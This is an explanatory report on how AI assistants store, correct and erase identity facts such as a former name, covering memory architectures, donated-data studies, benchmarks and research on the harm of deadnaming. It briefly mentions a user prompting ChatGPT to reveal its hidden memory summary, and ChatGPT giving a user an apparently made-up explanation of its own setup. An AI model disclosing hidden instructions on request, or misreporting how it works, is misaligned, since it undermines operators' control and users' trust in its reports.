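# Correcting and erasing identity facts in the long-term memory of AI assistants

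## Where an assistant keeps what it knows about a user

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. Most of it concerns projects and working habits, but some consists of identity facts, which are stored statements about who a person is, such as a name, gender, family status, religion, nationality or health condition. These facts can change, and sometimes a user wants one erased. Correcting or erasing one is partly a search problem, because the same fact tends to exist in several copies that different parts of the system wrote at different times.

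Dana, a hypothetical user, told her assistant two years ago that her name was Daniel. She had it write a CV, and later connected her email account so it could help with replies. She now uses the name Dana and would like the assistant to use it too. She may have typed the old name only once or twice, but by now it could be stored in nine or ten places, some of which she has never seen.

### How a model with fixed weights comes to remember

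The language model inside an assistant consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. Anything else it works from has to be in the prompt, the text that the surrounding software gives it for each reply. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can process at once. When Dana closes a chat and opens a new one, the model starts again from the same weights, with nothing from the old chat in the window. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory methods, lists fixed context windows, static parameters and the weak preservation of state between interactions as the limits that memory systems are meant to get around.

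The way around them is mostly plain text. Software outside the model writes notes about the user to a store and later puts some or all of those notes back into the prompt. The simplest version fits in one line, which comes from *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for memories that leak into unrelated topics or make a model too agreeable. Let M be the set of memories {m₁, …, mₙ} stored for a user and q the user's new question. The prompt is then

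p = [M ‖ q],

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end, and the model generates its reply from p. Many deployed systems insert the full set of memories in this way. If one of Dana's notes reads "User's name is Daniel", those words precede every question she asks, whether it concerns a tax return or a soup recipe. Unless the note carries a date, the model has no way to tell that it is two years old.

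A full chat history is often too long to insert. The alternative is retrieval, in which the software searches the store and inserts only the passages that seem relevant to the question at hand. Some retrieval methods match words. Others use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding *a* for the question, compares it with the embedding *b* of each stored passage, and fetches the passages that score highest. A common score is cosine similarity,

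cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lies near 0 when they have little to do with each other.

If Dana asks for help with a cover letter, the software may fetch her old chat about her CV because the two are close in meaning, even though her question does not contain the word "Daniel". The old name then enters the prompt with that chat. The similarity score by itself gives no preference to the newer name, but designers can add filters for time, which Han and colleagues include among the retrieval methods they survey.

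OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes how the way ChatGPT writes memories has changed over two years. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, kept saved memories, which are separate short notes that the user can see as a list. The system wrote them during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats to work out what to carry forward. The 2026 version is based on that process, and users can review the result in a memory summary, a running description that the system writes and rewrites.

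OpenAI presents the new design partly as a way to fix outdated memories. In its example, the system has a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore in July, and once the trip is over it rewrites the note in the past tense and adds the year. The system can time that update by the trip's end date, but a name change has no such date, so the system has to learn of it from something the user says or does.

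Anthropic has moved in roughly the opposite direction, from a summary to individual topics. Claude's older memory, which some enterprise customers still have, condenses the chat history into a summary every 24 hours. The current version saves individual topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats when the user asks about them, using retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches text and adds it to the prompt. The topics are short files that a user can open and edit, and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, uses the same files, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google began rolling out a memory summary for Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge,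 2026) reported that it was officially for adults in the United States on a paid Google AI plan, though it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

### The places where "Daniel" may sit

The account profile is easy to overlook, because Dana filled it in when she signed up and has had little reason to look at it since, but it can still reach the model. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that when ChatGPT is allowed to refer to past chats, it may also use the account name where that seems relevant. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes prompting ChatGPT to print the hidden summary it received about him. One line noted that he had not indicated what he preferred to be called, "but the name on their account is Simon Willison". The model was reproducing hidden text, so the exact wording could be off, but the line fits with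 what OpenAI now documents. If Dana's account still reads "Daniel", a system built like this can fall back on the old name even when every other note is correct.

Custom instructions are text that users write to tell the assistant who they are and how it should respond. If Dana began hers two years ago with "I'm Daniel, I work in logistics", that sentence stays until she rewrites it.

Saved memories are the most obvious place to look for a user's name. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a name as its first example of something a user might ask ChatGPT to remember, and OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything the user always wants it to keep in mind. Claude's topic files serve a similar purpose, but by default Claude does not store sensitive topics, which Anthropic says include gender identity, health and religious beliefs. Names are not on the published list.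 If Dana's change of name was part of a gender transition, Claude could therefore by default keep "Daniel" as an ordinary detail and leave out the reason it is wrong.

The memory summary may repeat the name, or omit it while other parts of the system still hold it. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's summary as a high-level view that does not necessarily include every detail or source that memory can draw on. Dana could read her whole summary, find no "Daniel", and still see the name in a reply. A remembered detail can also appear where it isn't relevant. When Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives, because he had mentioned it in earlier chats.

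Chat history, the stored text of past conversations, probably holds the most copies. It includes the message in which Dana gave her name, all the replies that began "Hi Daniel", and the CV, which has the name at the top and perhaps again in an email address. These are derived copies, which are messages, summaries or inferences made from the original fact that can still reveal it after the original is gone. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep chats separately from the notes made from them, so deleting a chat does not necessarily remove the note.

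Uploaded files are another store. ChatGPT keeps files in a Library, which its memory can draw on with some plans. Dana's Library may contain the finished CV, an older one that she uploaded as an example, and a scanned certificate in the name of Daniel.

Unlike the other stores, connected apps keep receiving new copies of outdated facts. Dana's inbox holds years of messages to Daniel from employers, a bank and relatives, and some of these senders will keep using the old name whatever she tells her assistant. ChatGPT can draw on Gmail, depending on plan and region. According to Google's *Make the switch*, Gemini can use Gmail, Photos, Search history and past chats if the user has granted access. The announcement also describes how to import memories from another company's assistant. The user asks the old assistant to summarize what it has stored and pastes the answer into Gemini. If Dana did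 this before she changed her name, a second company also has the name "Daniel".

Some copies don't appear on any settings page. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. These logs seem unlikely to show up in a reply, but the name can remain in them after the user deletes it.

The last place is the model's weights. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, so it could have trained a later model on Dana's old chats. That model's weights would have no entry for her to find and delete. Han and colleagues rate memory inside a model as the hardest kind to audit or delete from, and external stores as the easiest.

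### What real memory files contain

Dana is a made-up example, and the list above shows only where a name could be stored. Outsiders cannot inspect the companies' stores, but users can export their own data and give it to researchers. Two groups have collected ChatGPT's saved memories this way.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT data donated by 80 people, who had obtained it under the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Each donor had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The exported files record each update made by ChatGPT's memory tool. From these records, the researchers recovered 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 donors, and the messages that triggered them.

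Only 84 memory entries, or 4%, followed a message that explicitly asked the assistant to remember something, and 25 of the 65 users made such a request at least once. This count is rough because it relies on trigger terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that". It would miss "Call me Dana from now on", a clear instruction that contains none of the terms the paper lists.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, label the entries using the GDPR's own definitions. It marked 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Of the 65 people, 91% had personal data in memory and 54% had specially protected data. Names appeared in 41% of the entries with personal data, or between 11% and 12% of all entries. The labels are imperfect, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample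 of 100. The 28% figure also seems to understate how much the law covers, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. That would seem to include a note about a user's taste in music stored under that user's account.

A name can also appear in entries about something else. One example in the paper starts with the user's name and then records a fear of failure in career decisions. If an assistant had written Dana's notes this way, "Daniel" would appear in entries on work, health and hobbies, and correcting the one entry that states her name would leave the others unchanged.

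Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also occur in the user's history. They report this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users wrote, which is a broader claim. The history they used also includes earlier memories, so an entry that repeats an old mistake would count as grounded. The overlap falls to 47% when entries are compared only with the message that triggered them. In a second test, which seems more informative, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT had saved "User likes Nirvana".

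Both tests compare an entry with what the user said in the past. "User's name is Daniel" would get the top rating, since Dana did say it. An assistant can therefore score very well on faithfulness and still hold many stale facts (facts that were true when recorded but no longer are). The paper did not measure how many entries had gone out of date. It also notes that the donors were a small group from the paid research platform Prolific, mostly in the United States and Europe, and that it covers only ChatGPT.

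The larger collection comes from other parts of the world. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 saved memories from 766 users. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Names appeared in 14.6% and family details, such as marital status or children, in 3.7%. The smaller study found a similar share with names, which is somewhat reassuring given how different the donors were, though both figures may include other people's names. Garimella also checked each user's memories for contradictions, which might have shown old and new facts stored together, but he published no figure.

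His numbers need some caution. He did the analysis in a few hours for a blog post, and he writes that the results may not be fully correct. The data come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, for which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 paid donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through the crowdwork site Clickworker. Of these donors, 66% were men. The researchers' upload tool removed users' names and email addresses before the files left the donor's computer, which may have lowered the count of names.

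Two analyses of the same donations disagree on the share of memories that users asked ChatGPT to save. Garimella puts it at 0.6%. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, put it at 4.64%, using a multilingual keyword search that tolerated typing errors. They counted 7,051 records for the same number of users, probably because they merged entries from the same conversation. Neither method is obviously right, and the true share could be higher than both estimates if many users phrase their requests indirectly. Still, all three analyses put the share of memories that ChatGPT saved unprompted above 95%.

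Zaman and Hoque also noticed that when people asked about passing symptoms, ChatGPT saved them as standing conditions, in entries such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples but no count, so it is unclear how common this is. The examples suggest that some entries start going out of date as soon as the system writes them.

All of this evidence concerns saved memories, and the donations ended by February 2026. OpenAI introduced its rebuilt system four months later and now calls the list of separate notes "legacy". Nobody has published a comparable study of the newer memory summaries, or of Claude's or Gemini's memory. A system that draws on more chats and relies less on explicit cues probably picks up at least as many identity facts, but this is a guess.

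Other people's accounts also belong on the list. In Garimella's sample, 703 memories (5.8%), from 205 of the 766 users, held identifying information about someone other than the user, including spouses, children, colleagues and former partners. If Dana's brother once asked his assistant what to buy Daniel for a birthday, his assistant's memory may contain that name too, and Dana has no way of finding out.

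## What counts as an identity fact, and when one is out of date

Dana objects to "Daniel" because the name used to be right and no longer is. Another user might find that her assistant remembers a job she never had, or a correct diagnosis she never wanted it to keep. These problems need different repairs, and the right repair for one can make another worse.

### Facts, preferences and events

An identity fact, such as "lives in Leeds", describes who the user is and holds for a period of time. "Likes short answers" is a preference, which the user can change by saying so. "Moved in May" is an event. If the user did move in May, that stays true, but the move put "lives in Leeds" out of date.

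Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a benchmark for outdated memories, provide a useful notation. A user has attributes, such as location or health, and each attribute *a* has a value vₜ(a) at time *t*. The assistant cannot observe these values and has to work them out from what the user says. If the system stored the value *x* at time *s*, the fact is stale at a later time *t* when

vₛ(a) = x and vₜ(a) ≠ x.

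If vₛ(a) ≠ x, the fact was already wrong when the system stored it.

A fact can go out of date without the user saying so. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, but never says they have left Seattle. A change in one attribute can also cast doubt on facts about another, as a divorce does for an entry about holidays with the in-laws.

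Memory software often uses different categories. *QUMem* (2026) groups states and events together as "factual memories", although only the states can go out of date. The Memora benchmark, from *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), models users through preferences, activities and goals, with no category for identity. The instructions for extracting memories in *MemBubble* (2026) list occupation, location and identity as "stable personal background". These facts are usually stable, but the label does little to prompt a system to check whether they still hold.

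The classifier in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) has an identity category that covers nationality, religion, gender identity, values and beliefs. Health and marriage fall under other categories, and the classifier must put each memory in exactly one. In the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a memory can be of several kinds at once, which seems closer to how people talk about themselves. "I'm vegetarian", one of the survey's examples, could reflect a taste, a religious duty or a medical need.

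A name can also be treated as either an identity fact or a preference. If an assistant saves "User prefers to be called Dana", it has filed her name as a preference and may still keep "Daniel" as the fact. HL7, a standards organisation for health data, avoids this in its Gender Harmony guide with a field called "name to use". The patient usually supplies this name, which may differ from the legal name without either being an error.

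### Is "the user's name is Daniel" false?

Whether an identity fact is out of date depends on what the entry is meant to record. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of someone who moves from London to Manchester. After the move, a record that they live in London is inaccurate, but a record that they once lived there is still accurate. The ICO adds that an organisation must be clear about what it intends a record to show.

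Dana's entry will always be accurate as a record of what she said, but it is wrong as a record of the present. Its wording could fit either kind of record, but an assistant that uses it to greet her or sign her letters is treating it as a record of the present.

The confusion can begin when the system writes the note. *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces the extraction instructions of Mem0, a memory system for AI agents. In their example, a user says "Hi, my name is John", and the system stores "Name is John". This turns a remark made on a particular day into an undated claim about the present. The instructions in *DyadMem* (2026), another memory benchmark, preserve the record of what was said. If a user supplies a name later, the system must attribute it to that later message and never write it into earlier memories. Under that rule, Dana's old entries would keep "Daniel", which is harmless only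 if the assistant reads them as history.

Some systems store dates with each fact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes valid time, the period when a fact was true in the world, from transaction time, the period when the memory store held it. Suppose Dana changed her name in March and told her assistant in June. The valid time of "Daniel" ends in March and its transaction time ends in June, so the assistant held a stale fact for three months. A stored claim that was never true has a transaction time but no valid time.

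In practice the dates can be much rougher. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), valid time typically comes from the timestamp of the conversation, so "Dana" would be recorded as starting in June. When a user deletes an entry, the store closes both periods, so if she deletes a job she never had, the history would seem to show that she held it until the deletion.

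Dana might also reject the claim that "Daniel" was correct until March. For her it may be a deadname, a former name that a person, usually a transgender person, no longer uses. In *Deadnames and the Philosophy of Language* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Elek Lane imagines a man called Cesario who has rejected the name Viola. When someone remarks that Viola likes yellow, a natural reply is "That's not true. Cesario likes yellow." Taken literally, this implies that "Viola" does not refer to him at all. Another natural reply is "That's not his name anymore", which seems to imply that it once was. Lane leaves room for both accounts, but in his own work he pursues a third, that the speakers are really disagreeing about how to talk about Cesario.

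A memory system probably doesn't need to settle this question, because the present-tense note must be removed on any of these accounts. The accounts differ on whether "formerly Daniel" may replace it, since a user who holds that the name was never hers would object to that as well. A statement about documents, such as "Certificates issued before March carry the name Daniel", is safer because it is true on every account, and it is enough for an assistant that has to find an old certificate. HL7's guide similarly separates gender identity, which only the person can report, from "recorded sex or gender", which is what a particular document states and can include the issuer and date.

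### Five complaints and their remedies

| Complaint | Example | Remedy | Problem with a different remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact was never true | A job the user never had | Correct it | Superseding it implies that it was once true |
| It was true and has changed | "User's name is Daniel" | Supersede it | After a plain deletion, the system may pick the old name up again from an old chat |
| It is true but unwanted | A health condition the user mentioned once | Erase it | Superseding can keep it on record |
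| The assistant inferred it and the user never stated it | A gender guessed from hobbies | Stop inferring it | After a deletion, the system can make the same guess again |
| Its truth is in dispute | A diagnosis the user rejects | Annotate it | Overwriting it takes a side |

A fact that was never true can enter memory without anyone intending to deceive. Dash and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to "something more interesting". ChatGPT saved the new occupation, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, though the user's message had not mentioned it. The paper redacts the name, and the entry may well concern a fictional character. If a later version of the memory recorded this as the user's own job, superseding the entry would wrongly keep it as a job the user used to have.

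Databases do not always distinguish facts that were never correct from facts that are out of date. In HL7's *CodeSystem name-use* (2025), a list of labels for names in health records, the label "old" covers a name that is no longer in use and also one that "was never correct". Wikidata, a public database of facts run by volunteers, treats the two differently. According to its *Help:Ranking* page, editors mark a statement as deprecated if it was never correct and give it an end date if it used to be correct. They can use a separate label to show who disputes a statement. One reason to keep the errors is so that other editors know not to add them again. Keeping a record of errors could also help an assistant that rereads old chats avoid adding them again.

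Keeping an old value in memory does not help someone who wants it erased. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes Engram, a memory system with a rule never to delete a contradicted fact outright. It marks the fact as invalid and keeps the history, so that every fact can be traced to its source and to whatever it replaced. This design works well for a changed project deadline but poorly for a deadname. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, lists staleness, contradiction and authority confusion as the ways stored user facts fail. A fact that is accurate, current and unwelcome does not clearly fit any of these categories. Wikidata's editors have less trouble with unwelcome facts because their rules bar private personal information even from deprecated statements.

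People who go through the same identity change can want different things done with their old information. In *Digital Footprints and Changing Networks During Online Identity Transitions* (2016), Haimson, Brubaker and colleagues studied survey answers from 283 trans people who had transitioned while using Facebook. In 44% of cases the answers showed a wish to forget the past or actively manage its traces, in 25% they did not, and the rest were unclear. The questions focused on difficulties and most respondents were white, so the exact shares may not carry over to other groups. Still, automatically erasing every old name would go against what some of these people want, as would archiving every one. A similar conflict arises after break-ups. Pinter and Brubaker argue in *Behold the Once and Future Me* (2022) that existing tools are badly designed for people who want to present both an authentic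 past and a future identity.

The ICO's guidance on opinions is a good model for disputed facts. A doctor's early diagnosis can stay in a patient's file after tests disprove it, as long as the file shows that it was the doctor's opinion at the time and was later proved wrong. An assistant could likewise replace "User has bipolar disorder" with "A psychiatrist diagnosed bipolar disorder in 2023; the user disagrees". This doesn't determine who should settle the dispute, and courts have added their own tests of accuracy, but it at least stops the assistant from presenting one side as settled.

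### Hard cases

Suppose a woman returns to her earlier surname after a divorce, but her passport still has her married name. Both names are current, because she uses one and an official document carries the other. HL7's labels "usual" and "official" let a record hold both, whereas an assistant that stores only one name will get either her emails or her flight bookings wrong. When she renews the passport, only the official entry needs to change.

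When a survivor of abuse has changed her name and wants the old one forgotten, the assistant should erase both the old name and any statement that connects it to the new one. The old name is a true but unwanted fact, so updating the current entry is not enough. Her abuser already knows the old name, so it may be harmless by itself, but an accurate note such as "formerly Anna Reed" could expose her by linking it to the new one. Superseding the old name with dates and a pointer to the old value preserves that link. HL7 has a label for names that protect someone's identity, but applying it to the new name does not remove the link either.

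Suppose a user has left Islam and asks the assistant to update "User is Muslim". Superseding the entry with "User used to be Muslim" would be correct, but in some families and countries the new entry is more dangerous to her than the original. If she only wants the assistant to stop suggesting Ramadan recipes, it can remove the old entry without recording that she left.

An immigration status can lapse on a date known in advance. *STALE* recognizes a conflict only when the user sends a new message, but "has a student visa until 30 June" goes out of date on 1 July even if she says nothing. She may have renewed the visa, applied for another one or left the country, so the entry should become "status unknown since 30 June" until she says more. *Time and Space* (2026) describes a design that would make this update possible by storing separately when someone mentioned a fact, when the underlying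 event occurred and how long the fact is valid.

A user may object to a guessed gender because she never gave it, even if the guess is right. HL7's rule that gender identity comes only from the person would keep the guess out of that field, but it is harder to keep it from affecting the model's behaviour. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations between users and three small open models about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, many of them stereotyped. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which group the model associated with the user. Even when users had stated their gender at the start, stereotyped topics led the probes to find the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6% of the time.

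When users had stated nothing, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions such as "What is my gender?". Asking the assistant is therefore a poor way to find out what it has assumed. Pushing the models' internal activity towards the group a user had stated worked well for Neplenbroek and colleagues. Pushing it towards "no information" generally did not, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. At least in these models, it was easier to replace a guess with a stated fact than to stop the guessing, which is a problem for users who would rather not state a gender. The models date from 2024, and the study tested guesses based on topics, so a gender guessed from writing style alone might behave differently. Newer evidence about people described in texts is similar. In *ProText* (2026), models misgendered them less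 than 5% of the time when the text used gendered pronouns, but often when it gave no explicit sign of gender.

Finally, a user may be Sam at work and Samira at home. Both names are correct, so an assistant that always treated the newest name as the right one would switch between them whenever she changed setting. Some of the people Haimson and colleagues surveyed wanted similar options on Facebook, such as letting family see only their given name. Others kept two accounts, which Facebook's rules prohibited, and worried that shared friends would link them. HL7's guide allows a person to have several names to use, each with its own dates and a comment on when it applies.

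An assistant needs at least that much, along with some way of telling which setting it is in. Otherwise, people have to handle the exceptions by hand. A case in *Case Studies Accuracy*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, concerns two joint mortgage holders who had moved to separate addresses. Their bank knew this, but its system was designed for a single correspondence address, and staff had to manage any others outside the system. The bank sent one borrower's letters to the old address, where the tenants opened them.

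## What harm an old name or detail does when it comes back

Removing every "Daniel" takes work, both for Dana and for the company that runs her assistant. Whether it is worth doing depends on how bad resurfacing is, meaning that an assistant uses or states a fact the user has replaced, deleted or left behind. The case for preventing it has three premises:

1. It harms people to hear a discarded name, or to have it revealed to others.
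2. Assistants with memory do this to their users.
3. The harm is serious enough to justify the cost of prevention.

Researchers have studied this harm for years, though mostly in families, schools, clinics and social networks. It is much less clear how often assistants cause it, and nobody seems to have weighed the harm against what it would take to prevent it.

### Chosen names and mental health

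Russell, Pollitt and colleagues (2018), in *Chosen Name Use Is Linked to Reduced Depressive Symptoms*, surveyed 129 transgender and gender-nonconforming people aged 15 to 21 in three US cities. Of these, 74 had a chosen name different from their birth name. The researchers counted how many of four settings they could use it in (at home, at school, at work and with friends). Each additional setting was associated with a score 5.37 points lower on a 20-item depression scale, 29% less suicidal ideation and 56% less suicidal behaviour, after adjustment for personal characteristics and social support. The estimates are rough because the sample was small. For suicidal behaviour, the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 75% less.

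These differences are very large for one extra setting, and the name probably doesn't account for all of them. A teenager whose parents, teachers and boss all use the new name is likely to have an easier life in other ways too. The adjustment covers support in general, which is not the same as acceptance of the person's gender. Pollitt, Ioverno and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors and Mental Health Benefits of Chosen Name Use Among Transgender Youth*, studied the same group again and found that coming out to supportive family members predicted use of the name at home, and coming out to supportive teachers predicted its use at school. The effect could also run in reverse, since severe depression may make it harder to insist on a new name. A survey that questions people only once cannot separate these explanations.

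A larger study of younger patients found no reliable link between changing names and mental health. *Is Social Gender Transition Associated with Mental Health Status* (Morandini, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 357 children and adolescents with a diagnosis of gender dysphoria at a London clinic, about 60% of whom had changed their name. The rates of mood disorders, anxiety disorders and past suicide attempts noted by clinicians did not differ reliably between patients who had changed their name and those who had not. The estimates for mood disorders and suicide attempts were slightly higher among those who had.

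The study could still have missed a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that they could detect a 1.7-fold difference in the odds, but the calculation used 615 cases, including patients without a confirmed diagnosis, and the main analysis had only 357. Morandini and colleagues recorded whether a young person had taken a new name, whereas Russell and colleagues asked whether they were able to go by it. Russell's question is closer to Dana's problem, because she has already changed her name but her assistant keeps using the old one.

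*Gender-concordant identity documents and mental health among transgender adults in the USA* (Scheim, Perez-Brumer and Bauer, 2020) analysed the largest dataset, 22,286 responses to a 2015 survey. People whose documents all showed their preferred name and gender marker averaged 7.0 on a 24-point distress scale, compared with 12.2 for people with no such documents. Adjusting for income, age, family support, medical transition and other factors reduced the gap from 5.2 points to 1.9, so these factors accounted for more than half of it. The survey did not measure general social support, which might have reduced the gap further. Suicidal ideation was still 22% less common in the group with fully matching documents, but suicide attempts did not clearly differ. The associations were generally smaller for names than for gender markers.

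Other findings are also mixed. In *Mental health and wellbeing outcomes*, a study of young trans people in Australia, those who had affirmed their gender legally reported less distress, but those who had affirmed it socially did not. *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents* cites a review of 11 studies that found chosen names protective for adolescents, but adds that most of the research it covers is small, descriptive or cross-sectional.

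Continued use of a discarded name probably does some harm, but probably much less than the 2018 study reported. None of this research involves software or measures the effect of a single unwanted use of an old name like "Daniel".

### When platforms bring back the past

Social networks are a closer comparison, because there an algorithm often brings up the old detail. One woman in the survey by Haimson and colleagues kept two Facebook profiles, one for people who knew she was trans and one for people who did not. Facebook's photo-tagging feature then suggested her deadname for pictures of her, which she called "a horrible experience". About 19% of respondents raised names as a problem, and nearly as many raised photos and gender markers. Another respondent was glad she had not customised her profile's web address before transitioning, because Facebook allowed only one change.

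Reminders of a past relationship can also cause distress. *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?* (Pinter, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 19 people who had been upset by content about a former partner on Facebook. Ten had seen it in On This Day, a feature that shows users their old posts. One man, in the middle of a divorce, saw a message in which his wife had called him the best husband ever. Another had deleted everything he could find on his timeline, but the feature still showed him items stored elsewhere in his profile. A woman who considered herself good with technology saw a similar episode as a personal failure. The researchers recruited only people who had been upset, so the interviews show what this harm is like but not how common it is.

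Even the divorcing man hesitated when he learned during the interview that he could block memories of his wife, because some of them were good and he did not know what else he would lose.

In the best-known case, Facebook showed the blogger Eric Meyer an automatic "Year in Review" with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died of cancer. He coined the phrase "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty" to describe it. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) applied the phrase to chatbots. Its reporter had asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, and the picture included a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married. The ring may have come from an outdated memory, but an image model could also put one on an adult's hand without any memory of a marriage.

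### Exposure, danger and wrong forms

An old name can distress the user even when no one else sees it. Exposure happens when someone else sees the screen or receives the text, and it can do damage even if the name no longer bothers the user. If Dana shares her screen in a meeting and the assistant opens with "Hi Daniel", her colleagues learn something she may not have told them. An email the assistant drafts or a document it formats can also reveal the name to people she has never met.

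Asking someone else to correct an exposure can cause another one. A man in the Facebook survey could not ask friends to take down old photos, because that would have meant coming out to them. An employee who has to ask an administrator to change the name on a company AI account may likewise have to come out to the administrator.

Exposure can also lead to physical danger. In the survey that Scheim and colleagues analysed, a third of people whose documents did not match their gender presentation had experienced refusal of service, harassment or violence. These people had to show an identity document to a stranger, which is riskier than most conversations with an assistant. The platform studies include more personal threats: one respondent blocked his parents and several people with "stalker-ish tendencies" before transitioning, and a divorced woman blocked her former husband's circle to protect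 herself and her daughter. None of these cases involves an AI assistant, but they indicate who could be harmed most if an assistant put a name in the wrong email.

An old name can also cause more mundane, practical errors for anyone who changes their name, including people who have no feelings about the old one. A wrong name on a form can delay a payment or an appointment. Up-to-date records do not always prevent problems. *Trans*Forming Access and Care in Rural Areas* describes a patient who had legally taken a name usually given to women and tried to book an ultrasound of the scrotum. Her name and the order for the scan were both current, but the receptionist did not expect to see them together, and the booking took about ten minutes and a transfer to another person. Participants in the same study also described staff who used deadnames despite instructions in the chart not to. An assistant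 that stores several copies of a name can make the same mistake.

### How often assistants bring up the wrong thing

No published study appears to measure how often assistants use a former name or how assistant memory affects trans users. In the nearest work, *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or do not ask chatbots for health and relationship advice, and *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports what gender-diverse people thought of ChatGPT's stereotypes.

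AI assistants do have access to names they could misuse. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) reported that the user's name was the most common single memory in ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats. That was before the memory system began to draw on past conversations.

The best measurements of misplaced memories come from *PersistBench*. Each test gives a model a list of 4 to 16 memories about an invented user, followed by a question. In 200 of the 500 tests, some memories belong to a different part of life from the question, and the model fails if they distort its answer. *PersistBench* calls this distortion cross-domain leakage. Each model answers three times, and a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5. The model fails the test if any answer scores 3 or higher.

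Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%. The highest rate for any combination was 61%, for memories about education affecting answers about health. Another 100 tests check for the opposite problem, where a model fails to use a memory that would help.

| Model | Let irrelevant memories distort an answer | Did not make full use of helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
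| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 12% |

The leakage figures are not everyday error rates. A model wrote the test memories and questions, and a search procedure kept the variants most likely to make other models fail. People then checked that the results were realistic. When the researchers randomly shuffled memories between tests, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12.

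The scoring raises the figures as well. If a single answer fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in three is

1 − (1 − p)³,

which equals 53% when *p* is about 22%. Some tests are harder than others, so for a model that fails 53% of the tests, the average for a single answer lies somewhere between 22% and 53%. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and companies have released better ones since.

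For Dana, the definition of leakage matters more than the exact rate. The benchmark penalizes the use of irrelevant memories, and a name at the bottom of a cover letter is relevant. A model that signed her letter "Daniel" would have used its memory well by this standard. So *PersistBench* supports the claim that models bring personal details into places where they don't belong, but it provides little evidence about details that are relevant but out of date.

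A stale fact can also affect an answer without appearing in it. The remaining 200 tests ask factual questions that the user's stored beliefs or traits should not influence. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and the average for questions linked to identity was 96%. Turning memory off reduced these failures substantially. If an assistant's memory still lists a user as married or religious, that may bias its advice without the user seeing why.

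Reports from users are more direct, but they are anecdotes. In April 2025, NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* collected social media posts from people who said ChatGPT had addressed them by a name they had never given it. Some blamed the previous week's memory upgrade. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *Stop using my personal name*, a user complained that the name from their billing account had started appearing in chats, code and documents, and that they could find no setting to stop it. ChatGPT told them the name was part of how their workspace was set up, but this is weak evidence because models often make up explanations of their own software. Still, the account profile is a plausible source for these names, though none of the users mentions a former name.

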